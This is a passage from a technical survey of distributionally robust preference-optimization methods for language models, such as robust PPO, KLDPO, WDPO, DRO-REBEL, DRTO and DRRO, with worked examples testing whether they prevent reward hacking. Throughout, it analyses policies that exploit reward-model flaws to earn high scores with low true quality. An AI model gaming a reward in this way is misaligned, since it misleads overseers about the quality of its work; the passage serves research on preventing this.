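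These answers come from the optimized policy, so the sample can include exploits. But an exploit has a high score, so the adversary reduces its weight. Suppose the policy exploits a flaw on half its prompts, where its answers score 0.95 but have a true quality of zero. On the other half, the score and true quality are both 0.7. With ρ = 0.2 and no KL penalty, the adversary lowers the weight on the exploited prompts from 0.5 to 0.3. The robust value is 0.775, while the policy's true average quality is 0.35.

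The gains from robust PPO were small. At ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. At the other radii, accuracy changed by at most one point. On RewardBench, a policy counted as correct if it gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This measures how a policy ranks other models' answers, not the quality of the answers it finds by optimization.

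### Robust versions of direct preference optimization

KLDPO weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so the reweighted distribution has the same support as the data. Xu and colleagues fix the temperature τ rather than the radius of the ambiguity set, so the radius changes with the losses.

KLDPO reweights the training comparisons, which suits its main purpose of handling a change in whose preferences count. If a tenth of the comparisons express a minority's preferences, a policy that follows the majority has high losses on many of them, so KLDPO gives them more weight. It also gives more weight to mislabelled comparisons, and neither effect depends on ungraded answers.

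WDPO in principle covers ungraded answers, because it starts from a Wasserstein ball of order 2. But solving that problem exactly is impractical for a language model, so Xu and colleagues minimize

$$\text{average loss}+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i)\rVert^2}.$$

The penalty comes from a first-order approximation. If the adversary moves data point i a short distance δᵢ in the direction that raises the point's loss fastest, that loss rises by about δᵢ times the gradient's length. The average of δᵢ² cannot exceed ρ², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average loss rises by at most the penalty. For a radius that shrinks as 1/√n, the error in this approximation is of order 1/n.

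Distant outputs contribute only to that error. In the earlier example, four graded outputs at positions 0 to 3 each have a loss of 0.1, and an ungraded output at 10 has a loss of 1. Suppose the loss is flat around the graded outputs and rises only close to 10. The gradient at every graded output is then zero, so the penalty is zero. The exact ball of order 2 lets the adversary move probability ρ²/49 from position 3 to 10. If ρ shrinks as 1/√n, this probability shrinks as 1/n, as do the terms the approximation omits. At ρ = 0.5, the exact worst-case loss is about 0.105. If the loss at 10 were 1,000, the exact worst-case loss would be about 5.2, but the penalty would still be zero.

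The implementation narrows the set further. Tokens are discrete, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the token embeddings, but a small change to an embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real text. The label for which answer was preferred is also discrete and has no gradient, so the penalty leaves out changes in preference, even though they are the main reason for the method.

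When training is spread across many processors, each handles only a few comparisons, so the square root of their average squared gradient length is noisy. Xu and colleagues therefore use the average without the root. They justify this by treating the average as an upper bound on its square root, which holds only when the average is at least 1. For example, a gradient of length 0.1 adds 0.01ρ to the loss instead of 0.1ρ.

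The first experiment trained GPT-2 on preferences that weighted anger at 0.1 and fear at 0.9, then shifted the weights towards anger in testing. DPO's reward fell as the weights shifted, while the rewards of both robust methods were more stable. The policies wrote their own texts, but the same emotion classifier generated the training preferences and scored these texts. The test therefore measures the effect of new preferences and cannot show whether the policies exploited the classifier.

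In the second experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned from two objectives of the reward model ArmoRM. Both robust methods scored higher than DPO on all five test objectives, including three not used in training. Since the label has no gradient, WDPO's gains must be indirect. Its penalty may have kept the policy from overfitting the training preferences.

The third experiment used standard benchmarks. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on an instruction-following test was 0.55 for DPO, 0.62 for WDPO and 0.74 for KLDPO. With eight billion parameters, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on the same test (0.75 versus 0.62) and on hard mathematics (0.22 versus 0.03), but lower on a multistep reasoning test (0.36 versus 0.44). The results do not include scores from before preference training, so KLDPO may have improved the models' abilities or only reduced them less than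 DPO did. Xu and colleagues list reward hacking as future work.

Their theory also assumes good coverage, meaning that every distribution in the ball contains comparisons that vary in all directions of the feature space. A KL ball of radius log n around n comparisons violates this assumption when there are two or more features, because it contains distributions that put all the probability on one comparison.

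### Sets that follow the policy

DRO-REBEL addresses support mismatch more directly, because it moves the centre of the ambiguity set. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The set is centred on this sample, so if the policy starts to produce a new exploit often, the exploit soon appears in the sample at the centre.

The underlying algorithm, REBEL, chooses the next policy π to minimize the squared error

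$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi_t(a_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_2)}{\pi_t(a_2)}\right]-\big[r(a_1)-r(a_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

Here πₜ is the current policy, a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, r is the reward model's score, and η determines how far the policy moves in one round. The error is zero if the log-odds between the two answers change by η times the difference in their scores. A large loss therefore means that the change in the policy does not closely match the reward model's scores, but the loss does not measure whether those scores are right.

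In the three-answer example from the first section, answer C scores 0.64 and answer A scores 0.62, but their true acceptabilities are 0.4 and 0.9. A flexible policy can fit the score differences exactly, which makes every loss and gradient zero. The KL, χ² and Wasserstein versions therefore give the same update as ordinary REBEL, at any radius. With η = 10, each round multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(0.2). C starts about 25 times less likely than A, catches up after 16 rounds, and keeps gaining.

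The theory in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* rules this out by assuming that the observed score difference is the true difference plus noise that averages zero for any given pair of answers. In the example, the observed difference between C and A is 0.02 and the true difference is −0.5. The error is 0.52 every time, so averaging over more samples does not reduce it.

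A second assumption is that the two answers in each pair differ enough, in every round and under every distribution in the set, for the data to determine the policy's parameters. This fails under strong optimization. If the policy settles on one answer per prompt, the two answers are identical and provide no information.

Under these assumptions, with further technical conditions for the Wasserstein and KL sets, the paper proves that the squared error of the estimated parameters shrinks as d/n, where d is the number of features. Xu and colleagues had proved a rate of 1/√n for their methods. The paper also identifies and fills a gap in their proof, which applies a bound for fixed parameters to parameters chosen from the data.

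Its Wasserstein version uses the same kind of gradient penalty as WDPO, and its KL version reweights the current batch. For the χ² version, the paper minimizes a formula over a threshold u:

$$u+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-u,\,0)^2}.$$

As printed, the formula has no minimum for a radius ε below ½, because the total eventually keeps falling as u decreases. With the paper's definition of the χ²-divergence, the standard formula has 1 + ε where the printed one has 2ε.

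The experiments repeat the emotion and ArmoRM tests. The χ² version was the most stable as the emotions changed, and the robust versions did better on unseen ArmoRM objectives than the corresponding versions of DPO. A further test uses pairs of answers ranked by people and counts how often training made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. None of these tests compares a flawed reward model with a separate measure of quality as training continues.

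### Robust training on mathematics questions

DRTO also draws its minibatches from the current policy. It extends Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a form of PPO that gives a reward for each token as well as for the whole answer. The adversary reweights complete answers according to their PPO loss, which is high when an answer earned less reward than expected. As in robust PPO, an exploit that earns more reward than expected has a low loss and gets less weight.

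The KL version computes the worst-case weights exactly. The χ² version uses the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. This sum equals the worst case if the required weights are all nonnegative and exceeds it otherwise.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics prompts and tested it on other collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on three variants. The last two rows are for PPO without token-level rewards.

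| Training | GSM8K | With a prompt to reason | With altered numbers and distractions | In German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 73.2 | 74.4 | 53.0 | 60.8 |
| DRTO, χ² set | 79.9 | 83.2 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| DRTO, KL set | 78.5 | 79.6 | 56.2 | 66.0 |
| PPO | 73.2 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 62.0 |
| PPO with the χ² set | 73.8 | 75.6 | 53.2 | 62.4 |

DRTO's gains over RTO are substantial, and the benchmarks check answers against correct solutions. But the shifts are in the questions, and adding the χ² set to ordinary PPO improved it by at most 0.6 points. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested on GSM8K itself, DRTO and RTO both scored about 80%.

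The radius also made little difference. With the KL set, accuracy on GSM8K was 78.4% at a radius of 0.001 and 78.3% at 0.5. At the smaller radius, the weights typically differ from equal weights by only about 4.5%, yet accuracy was five points above RTO's. Most of the gain may therefore come from something other than the amount of reweighting, such as variation between training runs, and Jin and colleagues report no standard errors.

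They attribute the improvement partly to the robust term "downweighting or penalizing" answers with unusually high losses, but the KL formula increases the weight of those answers.

### A set around the reward values

An ambiguity set over rewards can cover an ungraded answer directly. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues imagine a list of all possible answers, with r̂ᵢ as the reward model's score for answer i. They allow any distribution over such lists of rewards within a Wasserstein distance δ of the reward model's list. The average reward is all that matters for a policy's value, so the set reduces to the rewards s that satisfy

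$$\sum_i |s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta.$$

The formula uses the distance on which the practical algorithm is based, one of several in the paper. The formula does not distinguish between graded and ungraded answers, so Step 1 of the support argument has no counterpart here.

Ordinary DRO would maximize a policy's worst-case average reward over this set. The adversary would use the whole budget δ to lower the reward of the policy's most probable answer. DRRO instead minimizes the worst-case regret, where regret is how much more average reward the best policy would have received under the same rewards.

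Compare a policy π with a rival that always gives answer i. Raising the reward of i by one unit increases the regret by 1 − πᵢ. Lowering the reward of another answer j increases it by πⱼ, which is never more than 1 − πᵢ. The adversary can therefore spend the whole budget on raising i, and the worst regret is

$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i.$$

The table gives the policies that minimize this regret in the three-answer example. The reward model's absolute errors in that example sum to 0.64, so the set contains the true rewards when δ is at least 0.64.

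| Budget δ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | True acceptability, DRRO | True acceptability, ordinary DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Both methods improve on the policy that always answers C, but neither reaches the original generator's 0.74. They give C a probability of at least a third, compared with 2% under the generator, because the set does not depend on how common an answer is or whether anyone has graded it. Wang and colleagues show that DRRO can be less pessimistic than ordinary DRO if the true rewards rank answers in the same order as the reward model does. The example does not meet that condition, and DRO does slightly better at δ = 0.1.

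Flaws that can be worded in many ways cause a larger problem. Suppose C stands for a hundred texts, each with a score of 0.64 and a true acceptability of 0.4. With δ = 0.64, DRRO spreads its probability over the hundred texts and gives A none. The budget must now be 24.4 to contain the true rewards. At that budget, the policy is almost uniform over all 102 answers, so it gives the flawed texts 99% of the probability. If the list included every possible text, a uniform policy would almost always write random strings.

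The practical algorithm avoids that extreme because it uses only answers that the policy samples. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to each prompt and compares them. DRRO adds a bonus for answers with a high score and a low probability, using a smooth estimate of the maximum in the regret formula. An answer that is never sampled cannot receive the bonus, however large its reward might be within the ambiguity set.

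Wang and colleagues measured over-optimization with a held-out "gold" reward, a stand-in for true quality. The best version of their method, which adjusts δ as the policy moves away from the starting model, reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. GRPO reached 1.27, PPO 1.20 and ordinary DRO 0.79. This is the most relevant of these experiments because the outputs come from optimization and a separate model scores them. But a gold reward model can also be flawed, and a developer without one would not know when the reward had peaked.

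### The reward changes behind a KL penalty

The usual KL penalty on a policy is itself a form of robustness to reward errors, as Brekelmans and colleagues explain in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022). Let π₀ be the reference model, β the strength of the penalty, and Δ(y) the amount by which an adversary lowers the reward of answer y. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-\Delta]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 1.$$

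The proof uses a standard inequality. For any Δ, the average of Δ under π is at most β·KL(π‖π₀) plus β times the logarithm of the average of exp(Δ/β) under π₀. The constraint makes that logarithm zero or less. Setting Δ = β log(π/π₀) meets the constraint and turns the inequality into an equality.

The adversary can lower the reward of an answer y by at most β log(1/π₀(y)), so it can lower the rewards of rare answers more than those of common ones. If an answer has zero reference probability, the adversary can lower its reward without limit. This set does distinguish C from A. With β = 0.07, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.84, B 0.11 and C 0.05, and the policy's true acceptability is 0.84. Splitting C into a hundred wordings does not change these results, because the wordings' reference probabilities add up to C's original one.

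The equivalence can also guarantee a lower bound on the optimized policy's true acceptability. Let Δ be the amount by which the reward model overrates each answer, which is −0.28, −0.12 and 0.24 in the example. At β = 0.07, the average of exp(Δ/β) under the generator is 0.71. This is below 1, so the true rewards lie in the set, and the policy's true acceptability is at least 0.58, the value of the penalized objective.

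Checking that condition requires knowing the errors on rare answers. C contributes 0.62 of the 0.71, although it has only 2% of the probability. A sample of ten A's and ten B's gives an estimate of 0.10. Because this sample contains no overrated answer, any β, however small, would appear to satisfy the condition. At β = 0.005, the penalized objective is 0.62, but the policy chooses C 69% of the time and its true acceptability is 0.56. The formula covers C, but the developer cannot tell from the graded sample whether the penalty is strong enough.

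If the overrating is heavy-tailed, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, the average of exp(Δ/β) is infinite for every β, which rules out the guarantee.

### Predicted uncertainty for ungraded answers

A developer can instead train a reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, then evaluate the answer by its worst average reward in a KL ball around that distribution. If the prediction is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the worst case in a ball of radius ρ shifts the whole distribution down, and its average is

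$$m-s\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

This works well if s is large for answers unlike the graded ones. Suppose the reward model predicts a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.05 for A, and a mean of 0.64 for C. With ρ = 0.5, A's robust reward is 0.57, so the policy prefers A if C's standard deviation exceeds 0.07. But if the sample contains only A's and B's, C's predicted mean and standard deviation both depend on how the reward model extrapolates.

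The support problem can also occur with grades. If the model predicts probabilities for a fixed list of grades and gives zero probability to a grade of 0.4 for answer C, every distribution in a KL ball around the prediction also gives that grade zero probability.

Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER does not explicitly predict uncertainty, but its guarantee still depends on coverage. When a method does predict uncertainty, a policy trained to raise m − s√(2ρ) gains most from answers where the reward model's score is wrong and its predicted uncertainty is low. Researchers could search for such answers with the attacks that Bukharin and colleagues used to find overrated answers, but people would still have to grade the results.
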